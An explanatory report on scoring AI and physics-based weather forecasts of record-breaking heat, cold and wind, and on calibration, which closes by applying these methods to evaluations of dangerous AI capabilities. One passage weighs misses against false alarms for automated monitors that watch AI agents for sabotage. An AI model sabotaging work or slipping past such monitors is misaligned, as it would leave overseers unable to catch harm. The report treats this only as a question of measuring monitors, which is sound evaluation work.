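| All | 36.0°C | 0.0°C |
| Record broken | 39.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Record broken by more than 1°C | 39.9°C | 3.9°C |
| Record broken by more than 2°C | 40.7°C | 4.7°C |
| Record broken by more than 3°C | 41.6°C | 5.6°C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin, as it did in Zhang's data, but this forecast has no cap and no difficulty with extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given forecast situation, raising the cutoff never reduces the shortfall. A model with a real cap would also produce a rising curve, so we can't tell from the curve whether a model has one.

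*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that selecting observed records favors a single physical run such as HRES, because a single run doesn't shrink towards the average. That is true of the number of records it forecasts. In the example, an ideal single run would go above 38°C on 16% of afternoons, as often as the real temperature does, while the average never would.

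It isn't true of the size of the errors, however. Let Z be the outcome, μ the mean of the possible outcomes, and X an ideal single run, drawn independently from the same distribution as Z. Among cases where Z exceeds some level u,

E[(X − Z)² | Z > u] = E[(μ − Z)² | Z > u] + Var(X)

An ideal single run is therefore too cool by the same amount as the average, but has a larger squared error. In the example, its root-mean-square error on record days would be about 3.8°C, compared with 3.2°C for the average.

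The mismatch between averages and single runs explains why machine-learned models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors when records were broken. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases, whereas an ideal extra run would have been warmer only about half the time. HRES may have carried information that the ensemble lacked, perhaps from its finer grid, or it may simply have had a warm bias. It also had the advantage of being compared with an analysis from the same system. Zhang may also be right that machine-learned models really do fail beyond the record.

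### Forecasts with the same information and different scores

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) use simulated weather in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* to show how much a score can depend on the type of forecast. They drew 10,000 outcomes and gave several forecasters the same information. One predicted the mean of the possible outcomes, one the median, and one the 90th percentile, which the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding.

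| Forecast | Root-mean-square error | Average absolute error | 90th-percentile loss | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Lower is better throughout. Each of the first three scores has a different winner, though none of the forecasters knows more than the others.

The last column applies Gneiting and colleagues' remedy. For each model, they use the outcomes that followed each forecast value to turn that value into a probability distribution. The only constraint is that a higher forecast can't lead to a lower distribution. They then score these distributions with the CRPS. If a model is always 3°C too cool, the error doesn't affect its score because this conversion removes it.

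This "potential" score uses the test outcomes to correct the forecasts, so it measures how useful they could be rather than their usefulness as issued. Someone who cannot correct the raw output needs a different score.

### HRES against three machine-learned models in 2022

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several methods to score 2022 forecasts from HRES and three machine-learned models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. They compared all four models' forecasts with the ECMWF analysis that the models had started from, and again defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017.

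When they scored only observed records, HRES generally came out best, as in the April study. When they instead used a threshold-weighted squared error, which includes every case but counts only the part of the error beyond the record, HRES did considerably worse than all three machine-learned models at longer lead times. With the potential score, restricted to the range beyond the record, neither HRES nor the machine-learned models were consistently better. Aurora was best for heat ten days ahead, Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold at medium and long range, and the models differed less on wind as the lead time grew.

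The counts of hits, misses and false alarms explain most of this. The table gives the share of records each model missed, then the share of its record forecasts that were false alarms, pooled over all lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
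| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |

For every 100 observed heat records, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were hits and 99 were false alarms. Aurora forecast 38, with 27 hits and 11 false alarms. A score computed only on observed records excludes HRES's 99 false alarms. In the threshold-weighted score, false alarms made up 86% of HRES's penalty for heat.

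That score penalizes false alarms heavily because of how squared error works. Suppose the record is 40°C. A forecast of 38°C followed by 42°C is a miss, and a forecast of 42°C followed by 38°C is a false alarm. The squared error is 16 for both. Integrating twice the distance to the outcome over the temperatures between the forecast and the outcome gives this 16. The weighted score keeps only the part of the integral above 40°C, which is 4 for the miss and 12 for the false alarm.

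- In the miss, the outcome is 42°C, so the charge falls from 4 at 40°C to 0 at 42°C and adds up to 4.
- In the false alarm, the outcome is 38°C, so the charge rises from 4 at 40°C to 8 at 42°C and adds up to 12.

The score therefore penalizes the false alarm three times as much as the miss. If 38°C and 42°C were the only possible outcomes, a forecaster choosing between them would score best by forecasting 42°C only when its chance was above 75%. That threshold suits a model trained to predict the average, but few emergency planners would wait for a 75% chance. Biegert and colleagues warn against treating the three-to-one ratio as an economic cost and acknowledge that the score arguably favors models trained to minimize squared error.

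The cost-loss rule is a better way to choose between the two models. For every 100 heat records, HRES has 26 more hits and 88 more false alarms than Aurora. HRES is therefore the better choice when precautions cost less than 26/(26 + 88), or about 23%, of the loss they prevent. A hospital that can call in extra staff for less than that would do better with HRES if it has to use the forecasts without adjusting them.

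Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted score into parts that measure discrimination (how well the forecasts separate record days from other days) and miscalibration. Discrimination was similar for all the models, although Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, and users can correct much of that, for example by acting whenever Aurora's forecast comes within about a degree of the record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper with three of the same authors, used the potential score throughout and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative models in most settings, including at record thresholds.

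### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Single forecasts make it hard to judge how well a model predicts record-breaking events, because one number cannot express, for example, a 20% chance of a record. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared two machine-learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a post-processed version of the physics-based ensemble, with its average and spread corrected using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

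The test covered forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. The team set a separate record for each grid cell, month and hour of the day, using the years 1979 to 2017, so an unusually warm night could break a record even if the afternoons in that month were hotter. They scored every case, whether or not it broke a record.

For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, with a 90% interval of 23% to 26%. WeatherGen's was 21% better (20% to 22%), and post-processing improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%. The intervals apply only to 2022 and don't account for variation between years.

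The raw physics-based ensemble also missed many records. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than any of its 50 members predicted, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physics-based member even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the machine-learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

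These percentages again cover only days when a record fell, so an ensemble can improve its figure by predicting too much heat everywhere. The post-processed physics-based ensemble's figure was 9% to 16%, as good as those of the machine-learned ensembles, but three days ahead it forecast records about 40% too often. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen missed few records while forecasting very nearly the right number, which is much stronger evidence of skill. Their lead varied by region, and WeatherGen's improvement for records was only 1% to 2% in Australia and the southern extratropics.

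Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind, using four machine-learned ensembles on a coarser grid. They scored the forecasts with a threshold-weighted CRPS, with the old record as the threshold. Two days ahead, the four ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage fell to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the four scored 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

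About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage in two-day heat forecasts came from cases with no record, where it assigned less probability to records that never happened. When a record did fall, its penalty was almost the same as the physics-based ensemble's. For the other three models, 54% to 58% of the gain came from cases without a record. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but a reader who saw only the overall score might assume that WeatherNext 2 was much better at forecasting the record heat that occurred.

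The result was different for cold. For the most extreme cold records, those more than two local standard deviations beyond the previous record, WeatherNext 2's average penalty on the events themselves was about half the physics-based ensemble's. There were only 203 such cases for cold and 28 for heat, and neighboring cells often belong to the same event, so one year of data is too little to draw strong conclusions about the most extreme records.

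Machine-learned models remain weakest at forecasting wind. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared ECMWF's two operational ensembles, one physics-based and one machine-learned, at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. The physics-based ensemble's raw wind forecasts were substantially better at every lead time, though post-processing removed much of the gap. The study covered wind in general rather than record winds, and the machine-learned ensemble's grid was about three times as coarse. The results still show that running a machine-learned model as an ensemble isn't enough to make it outperform a physics-based one.

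Wessel and colleagues conclude that any problem with extrapolation doesn't currently make machine-learned probabilities of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Their evidence supports that conclusion, but they don't claim to have ruled out such a problem.

### A review that still favors physics

In November 2026, Messori, Lau and colleagues reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They concluded that physics-based models still do better than machine-learned models on record-breaking weather and on the intensity of events. They also found broad agreement that machine-learned models mostly do better on temperature extremes and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Evidence on heavy rain was mixed.

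The review included only peer-reviewed work found in a search on 30 October, so it left out the October preprints that compared the models on records in other ways. Only a handful of its 73 studies dealt with records, and almost all of those tested models that give a single forecast. Zhang's April study was the only systematic global test among them, so citing both it and the review as evidence about records largely counts the same result twice. Messori and colleagues say they know of contrasting unpublished results and would not be surprised by further gains for machine-learned models.

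More studies support the review's argument about intensity. Machine-learned models often predict a cyclone's position correctly but underestimate its winds. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, machine-learned models predicted the front's timing and location better than operational physics-based models did, but they didn't reproduce the sharp temperature contrast. The machine-learned forecast might be preferable for deciding when to move cattle indoors, but there is more reason to consult a physics-based one about how sharp the temperature change will be.

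In one case in the review, GraphCast and AIFS forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Researchers attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the world that the models were trained on. Forecasting a local record is therefore an imperfect test of extrapolation, because the training data may include similar events from other places.

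On present evidence, machine-learned models that give a single forecast predict too few records when used without adjustment, while the best machine-learned ensembles outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat and mostly on record cold. The evidence on record wind is inconclusive. According to Physics World, Zhang's group is now running its tests on probabilistic machine-learned models, although companies keep some of the newest ones private.

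### Comparing AI models on dangerous tasks

None of these studies is about dangerous AI capabilities, so applying their methods there is an inference. The examples that follow use invented numbers.

AI evaluators can easily make the same mistake of comparing an average with a single run. Suppose two AI models are equally good at a simulated ten-step cyberattack. Each completes all ten steps in 10% of attempts and three steps in the rest. One developer reports its model's average, 3.7 steps. The other reports the best of ten attempts, which has a 65% chance of reaching all ten steps. A regulator reading both reports would probably conclude that the second model was far more dangerous. If both developers published the share of attempts that reached each step, the regulator would see that the models were equally capable.

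Elicitation raises a similar problem to post-processing. Testing two models as released shows what ordinary users can do with them. A test after evaluators have trained both models further on the task is closer to the potential score, because it shows what abilities training can bring out. The second test matters more if an attacker could do the same training, as with models whose weights are public.

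Using the same instructions for every model can be unfair, though, because instructions that evaluators write while working with one model may suit another badly. Scoring forecasts by squared error similarly favors models trained to minimize it. Evaluators could instead give each developer the same hours and computing budget to get the best out of its own model. This makes the effort comparable, but it relies on developers trying hard to make their own models look dangerous, so outside testers would need the same opportunity.

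Weather researchers also set their thresholds using only data from before the test year. An AI evaluator could do something similar by freezing a list of tasks that no model had completed by, say, 1 January 2027, and then testing every later model on the whole list. Completing one of these tasks would be equivalent to breaking a record. If evaluators chose the tasks after seeing the results, they could make almost any model look alarming or harmless. A frozen list will gradually become too easy, so evaluators would need to add a new list each year and keep reporting results on the old one.

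A single score can hide a choice about which mistakes matter. Two automated monitors that watch AI agents for sabotage could have the same record as HRES and Aurora on heat. For every 100 real cases, the first would catch 53 and raise 99 false alarms, and the second would catch 27 and raise 11. The first monitor's developer could advertise that it catches nearly twice as much sabotage, and the second's that most of its alarms are real. Publishing all the counts would let each buyer decide how much misses and false alarms matter. But a developer with five scores can still lead with the most flattering one, so it should name its main score before the test and explain how that score weights misses and false alarms.

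The average over all tasks can also hide progress on the ones that matter most. Suppose a cybersecurity test has 500 tasks, and only five require a kind of attack that nobody has published. A model that goes from solving none of those five to solving all of them raises its overall score by one percentage point. Evaluators should report familiar and unprecedented tasks separately, as Messori and colleagues recommend for weather.

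Cases like Dubai's rain make the tasks hard to sort. An attack that is new to power stations may closely resemble a published attack on banks. A model that succeeds at it may be drawing on the published example, so its success is weaker evidence that it can invent attacks, though the attack is just as dangerous to the power station. Developers can search their training data for close matches, but outside evaluators usually can't, so developers would have to share the results.

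A separate result for unprecedented tasks will also be very uncertain. If a model fails all five such tasks, its chance of success on similar tasks could still be as high as 45%, since a model with that chance would fail five independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time.

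## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match what happens

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Most of the difference between HRES and the machine-learned models on record-breaking weather came from miscalibration, which users can largely correct. Calibration is still easy to overrate, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything that distinguishes tomorrow from any other day.

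### The reliability diagram

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain on 100 days and uses only three probabilities. The numbers are invented.

| Stated probability | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. This forecaster's left-hand point is above the diagonal and the right-hand one is below it, which is a sign of overconfidence, because the stated probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. If all the points were above the diagonal, the stated probabilities would be too low.

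Forecasts take many values, so analysts usually sort them into bins, but the choice of bins can change how well calibrated the forecasts appear. Biegert and colleagues used isotonic regression instead. This method starts with a separate group for each forecast value. If the event followed a higher forecast less often than a lower one, the method merges the two groups and uses the event's frequency in the combined group. The resulting curve never falls and gives a corrected probability for each stated one.

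### Uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration

Correcting the forecasts also makes it possible to split an average score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the Brier score from always forecasting the overall frequency. It rained on 40 of the 100 days, so always forecasting 40% scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts improve on that score. Forecasting 20%, 50% and 75% instead of 10%, 50% and 90% would have scored 0.1925, an improvement of 0.0475. Miscalibration is how much worse the actual forecasts scored than the corrected ones, which is 0.202 − 0.1925 = 0.0095.

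The table compares this forecaster with two stranger ones over the same 100 days.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% or 90%, as above | 0.240 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.202 |
| Always 40% | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 2% before every rainy day, 1% before every dry one | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

The forecaster who always says 40% is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The one who says 2% before every rainy day and 1% before every dry day has the worst score, but a user who noticed the pattern could read 2% as 100% and 1% as 0% and have perfect forecasts. No such conversion would help with a constant 40%, because it would give the same answer every day. Users can therefore correct miscalibration afterwards, but they need new information to make up for missing discrimination. Meteorologists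 therefore aim for forecasts that are as sharp as possible (concentrated on a narrow range of outcomes) while remaining calibrated.

Correcting miscalibrated forecasts can help less than expected. When isotonic regression is fitted to the same cases used for scoring, the corrected forecasts can't do worse than the originals, so in a small sample part of the apparent improvement is luck. A fair test fits the correction to old cases and applies it to new ones. The correction also depends on the forecaster's habits staying the same. If an AI evaluator finds that its probabilities have been too low and starts raising them, a user who is still adjusting them upward will overshoot.

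### Rank histograms

An ensemble gives a range of temperatures or wind speeds rather than one probability, so it needs a different check. An analyst sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the observation falls among them. With four members, the observation can fall in five places: below them all, in one of the three gaps between them, or above them all. If the observation behaves like one more member, each place is equally likely. A rank histogram shows the counts for each place over many cases, and it should be roughly flat.

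Suppose that over 100 cases, the counts for the observation's five possible places among the ensemble members are 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30. This U shape means the members are too close together, so the weather too often falls outside their range. A hump in the middle means they are too far apart, and a slope means the forecasts are biased. Kocsis and Baran calculate a reliability index by adding up the differences, ignoring sign, between each place's share of the cases and an equal share. The index is zero for a flat histogram. Here an equal share is 0.20, so the index is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.40. In the 2022 temperature forecasts that Wessel and colleagues examined, observations were above every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble far more often than below every member, so the ensemble was too narrow mainly on the warm side.

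A flat histogram doesn't prove the individual forecasts are sound. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a forecaster whose forecasts are too high or too low at random, with equal probability. The errors cancel out, so the histogram is flat even though every forecast is biased.

### Tail calibration

A forecaster can also be calibrated overall and wrong about extremes. Observations in the top 1% make up only 1% of a rank histogram, so even if the forecasts handle all of them badly, its shape hardly changes. Allen and colleagues therefore define tail calibration separately, using two checks on outcomes above a high threshold t. The first is the occurrence ratio:

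occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t

This should approach 1 as the threshold rises. A ratio of 2 means that extremes happened twice as often as forecast.

The second check concerns severity. If F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome of y or less, then for every outcome above t the analyst calculates

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

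Suppose a forecast gave a 10% chance of passing 38°C and a 4% chance of passing 40°C, and the temperature reached 40°C. Then z, the share of the forecast's probability above 38°C that lay below the actual temperature, is (0.96 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.6. Over many such cases, z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the values cluster towards 1, extremes tend to go further past the threshold than forecast.

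Forecasts have to pass both checks. A forecaster who halves the probability of every outcome above the threshold gets the severity right but the occurrence ratio wrong. If a forecaster gives the right chance of an extreme on average but assigns it to the wrong days, the ratio is right but the extremes are much more severe than forecast.

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They post-processed ECMWF's ensemble in two ways, one using a logistic curve and the other a generalized extreme value curve, which is designed for extremes. Both versions looked reliable overall. For rainfall above 10 millimeters, roughly the top 1% of observations, the logistic version was badly miscalibrated because its tail was too light. The extreme value version did much better, though formal tests still found some departures from calibration.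 Yet the logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, so a weather service that looked only at the usual score and histogram would have chosen the worse forecasts of heavy rain.

With record heat, post-processing caused the opposite error. Wessel and colleagues' post-processed ensemble had a CRPS 14% better than the raw one three days ahead, and its spread matched its typical errors better than the machine-learned ensembles' did. But it forecast extremes too often, with an occurrence ratio of 0.89 for the hottest tenth of temperatures and 0.72 for records. The raw ensemble forecast them too rarely, with ratios of 1.14 and 1.48. The post-processed ensemble probably overforecast because its bell curve gave too much probability to temperatures beyond the record.

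Allen and colleagues wrote that no methods yet existed specifically for recalibrating the tails of forecast distributions. Even miscalibration is therefore hard to correct where extreme cases are scarce.

### How many cases a low probability needs

Each point on a reliability diagram has its own sampling error. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the standard error of its observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n). Measuring that frequency to within half its value, at two standard errors, takes 16(1 − p)/p cases, or 1,584 for a point at 1%. Detecting a forecaster who always says zero takes the same number of cases.

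Events given a 1% probability could really happen 0.5% or 1.5% of the time. Measuring the frequency of an event with probability p to within a fifth of its value takes 100(1 − p)/p cases, which is 233 at 30%, 9,900 at 1% and 99,900 at 0.1%. If an evaluator gives each of 100 events a 1% probability and none happens, the true rate could still be about 3%. For any AI evaluator, the low-probability end of the reliability diagram, where the dangerous events are, will be nearly empty.

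### A calibration audit for AI evaluators

An auditor could still learn a lot from the rest of the diagram. The procedure below is inferred from weather practice, and its figures are invented.

The auditor first collects every dated statement in which an evaluator gave a probability for a definite event. Many old forecasts don't qualify. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score that prediction without knowing how accurate a forecast must be to count as "reliable". Someone other than the evaluator should choose at least some of the questions, because an evaluator could otherwise look calibrated by asking pairs of opposite questions and answering 50% to both.

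Next the auditor settles each statement by rules fixed in advance. Checking calibration before the statements' deadline can mislead. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 statements in January 2027, each giving a 20% chance that someone will get a certain model to do a certain task by the end of 2030. A year later, testers have succeeded at five. The other 95 can't count as false yet, so if the auditor includes only settled statements, all of them have come true and the 20% forecasts look far too low. Counting the other 95 as false would make the forecasts look too high, because only 5% would have come true.

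Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities. The forecaster's numbers still seemed too low until every deadline had passed. Lehmann also found the effect in 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 of those questions had settled with their deadline still to come, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points. He recommends leaving out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if the answer is already known. Evaluators could avoid a long wait by giving a separate probability for each year.

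With the remaining statements, the auditor can draw the diagram. Suppose 120 have passed their deadlines:

| Stated probability | Average | Statements | Events expected | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 2% | 60 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 5% to 30% | 15% | 40 | 6 | 11 |
| Above 30% | 60% | 20 | 12 | 13 |

If the probabilities around 15% were right, there would be only a 3% chance of 11 or more events, so this evaluator's estimates were probably too low in that range. The evidence is weaker for the lowest probabilities. Two and a half times as many events happened as expected, but three or more would happen by luck 12% of the time. These calculations assume that events are independent, which may not be true, because one breakthrough in AI could settle many of the questions at once.

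The auditor should also plot each subject separately. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration. For example, an evaluator might make 50 forecasts about cyber tasks and 50 about biology tasks, each at 20%. If 15 of the cyber forecasts and 5 of the biology forecasts come true, the pooled record of 20 out of 100 matches the stated probability exactly, even though the evaluator's probabilities were too low for cyber and too high for biology.

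Finally, the auditor publishes the counts behind every point and a measure of discrimination, so that an evaluator who always gives the base rate gets no credit for doing so. Readers would also benefit from seeing the corrected probabilities beside the originals. For example, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, gives experts' median forecasts for six events alongside calibrated versions in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

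### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Nobody has yet published enough settled forecasts about dangerous capabilities to fill such a diagram, but there are some results on forecasts about AI and on forecasts that AI systems make.

On general questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, variation between questions would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The result depends heavily on the choice of bots, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*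 reports a similar result on a different test. (Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.) Both comparisons measure overall accuracy, which mixes calibration with discrimination, and neither is specifically about AI capabilities.

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. In one tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well the best models would do by June 2025 on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). AI experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models achieved, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. Because faster progress in AI raises all three scores, these results are closer to one surprise than to three, and multiplying the experts' probabilities to get a joint chance of about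 2% would make them look too unlikely.

The institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. This was a serious error, but judging the forecasters by it alone would fall into Lehmann's trap. The study asked about several capabilities, most of which participants expected between 2030 and 2040. The ones that arrive first are bound to make the forecasts look too slow, so the forecasts can't be judged fairly until the outcomes for the others are known.

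Parry, Williams and colleagues later found the opposite error in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half of the novices had access to AI models from mid-2025.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
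|---|---|---|
| Median forecast: virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast: superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast: everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual success rate of 5.2% represents only about four people, so the underlying rate could plausibly have been as high as 13%, which is still less than half the median forecast. The superforecasters came closest, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and all 77 predictions were about one trial, so they test the forecasters on only a single event.

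Forecasters underestimated how well AI models would do on written tests and overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory with the models' help. Raising every AI forecast to correct the first error would have made the second one larger. An evaluator's record at predicting test scores is therefore a poor basis for correcting its predictions about what people will accomplish with a model.

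### From common questions to catastrophic ones

Tetlock and colleagues question whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to very rare events, and the same doubt applies to calibration. The rainfall study supports this doubt, and so does a much larger study, *The knowability of the future*, which examined about a million settled prediction-market contracts in twelve subject areas. It found them well calibrated, but it also found that markets systematically overestimated or underestimated outcomes in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026). In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success decays on less traditional questions.

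Parry and colleagues have more direct evidence. They asked the same 77 people for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. These forecasters had similarly good records on the trial, yet their estimates for the outbreak differed by a factor of more than 70, so we can't use those records to decide whom to believe.

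Less rare events provide a partial answer, because their errors can indicate the direction of the errors for rarer ones. The raw weather ensemble forecast too few moderately hot days, and its error was larger for records. The post-processed ensemble forecast too many of both, again with a larger error for records. Evaluators could calculate the same ratio for statements around 30%, 10% and 3%. The ratio can pool many different low probabilities, so they don't need a full bin at each one. If 400 independent statements between 0.5% and 5% add up to eight expected events and 15 happen, the evaluator's low probabilities are probably too low, because accurate ones would give a count that high less than 2% of the time.

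Researchers can also check the steps between a capability and a disaster by asking forecasters beforehand how each possible result would change their estimate. Parry and colleagues' participants said that if a repeat of the trial found AI raising novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Such answers may be unreliable. In the earlier study, experts put the yearly risk of a similar epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Parry and colleagues' participants, asked after AI had done so, still put the risk at 0.3%. The two studies asked different people slightly different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason to ask the same people again once the result is known.

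These checks are better at identifying bad evaluators than at confirming good ones. If events happen 1.1 times as often as an evaluator forecasts at around 30%, 1.5 times as often at 10% and 2.5 times as often at 3%, a developer has good reason to distrust that evaluator's 0.1% forecasts. If events happen as often as forecast at every level down to 3%, the developer has only a weak reason to trust the 0.1% forecasts, because a catastrophe may depend on things that none of the checked questions involved, such as how many people would try to cause one.

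## What counts as the true outcome

Scores and calibration checks compare a forecast with what happened, but two standard estimates of the weather disagree about which heat records were broken in 2022. Wessel and colleagues counted the records over land, treating each grid cell and time as a separate case. They found 622,799 in the ERA5 reanalysis and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

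The two datasets can disagree about whether a record fell even when they describe nearly the same weather. If the old record is 38.0°C and one dataset has 37.9°C while the other has 38.1°C, only the second shows a new record. Many of the unmatched records were on similar days and in nearby cells. The disagreement grows as events get rarer. Of the ERA5 temperatures above the local 90th percentile, 65% were also above it in the analysis, but only 51% of ERA5's records were also records in the analysis.

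Some of the differences are systematic. The analysis comes from a model with a 9 km grid. ERA5's 31 km grid smooths out mountains and coastlines, where the analysis has many more hot extremes. Wessel and colleagues also took the old records from ERA5 for both datasets, so wherever the analysis runs warmer than ERA5, it will produce extra records even in an ordinary year.

### Why a model does well on the data it learned from

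The choice of dataset changed which model looked better. When scored against the analysis, the machine-learned ensembles WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat. When scored against ERA5, they still had better Brier scores for records 84 hours ahead, but the physics-based ensemble did better at 72 hours. Most of the machine-learned models' deficit came from records that appear only in the analysis. These models had given those records higher probabilities than the physics-based ensemble had, which counted as hits against the analysis and false alarms against ERA5.

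The training data for both machine-learned models included the analysis. Wessel and colleagues got the opposite result for 2020 with a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5. It beat the physics-based ensemble on extremes when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against the analysis.

Suppose ERA5 is always 2°C too cool in a mountain valley because its grid is too coarse to resolve the valley. A model trained on ERA5 learns to forecast temperatures 2°C too low there. When forecasts are scored against ERA5, that model appears to have no error, while a model that gets the valley right appears to be 2°C too warm. ECMWF's physics-based model can get a similar advantage when it is scored against ECMWF's analysis, because the analysis starts from one of the model's own short-range forecasts and may keep some of its errors where observations are sparse.

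Researchers often avoid this by scoring each model against the dataset it started from or trained on. But for record-breaking events, that can mean testing the models on different lists of events.

### Checking against weather stations

A weather station measures the air directly, so its readings don't depend on any model's grid. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations and defined records by each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. The ranking from the analysis holds when the forecasts are scored against stations, though the 72-hour margins are much smaller than the 24% and 21% found with the analysis.

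All the models also missed more of the station records. About half of these records were hotter than every member of the machine-learned ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every member of the physics-based one. This is probably partly because a grid cell gives one temperature for an area many kilometers across, while a thermometer measures a single spot. Meteorologists call this kind of mismatch representativeness error, and CAWCR lists it alongside random errors and biases in the instruments.

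McGovern and colleagues prefer station readings for heat waves and freezes, and use ERA5 where no public observations exist. They warn, however, that sensors break, are poorly placed or stop reporting, and that their owners correct the data in different ways. Bröcker and colleagues also want benchmarks to include real observations, but caution that interpreting them takes expertise. The stations in Wessel's test are not fully independent of ERA5 or the analysis, because both use their readings.

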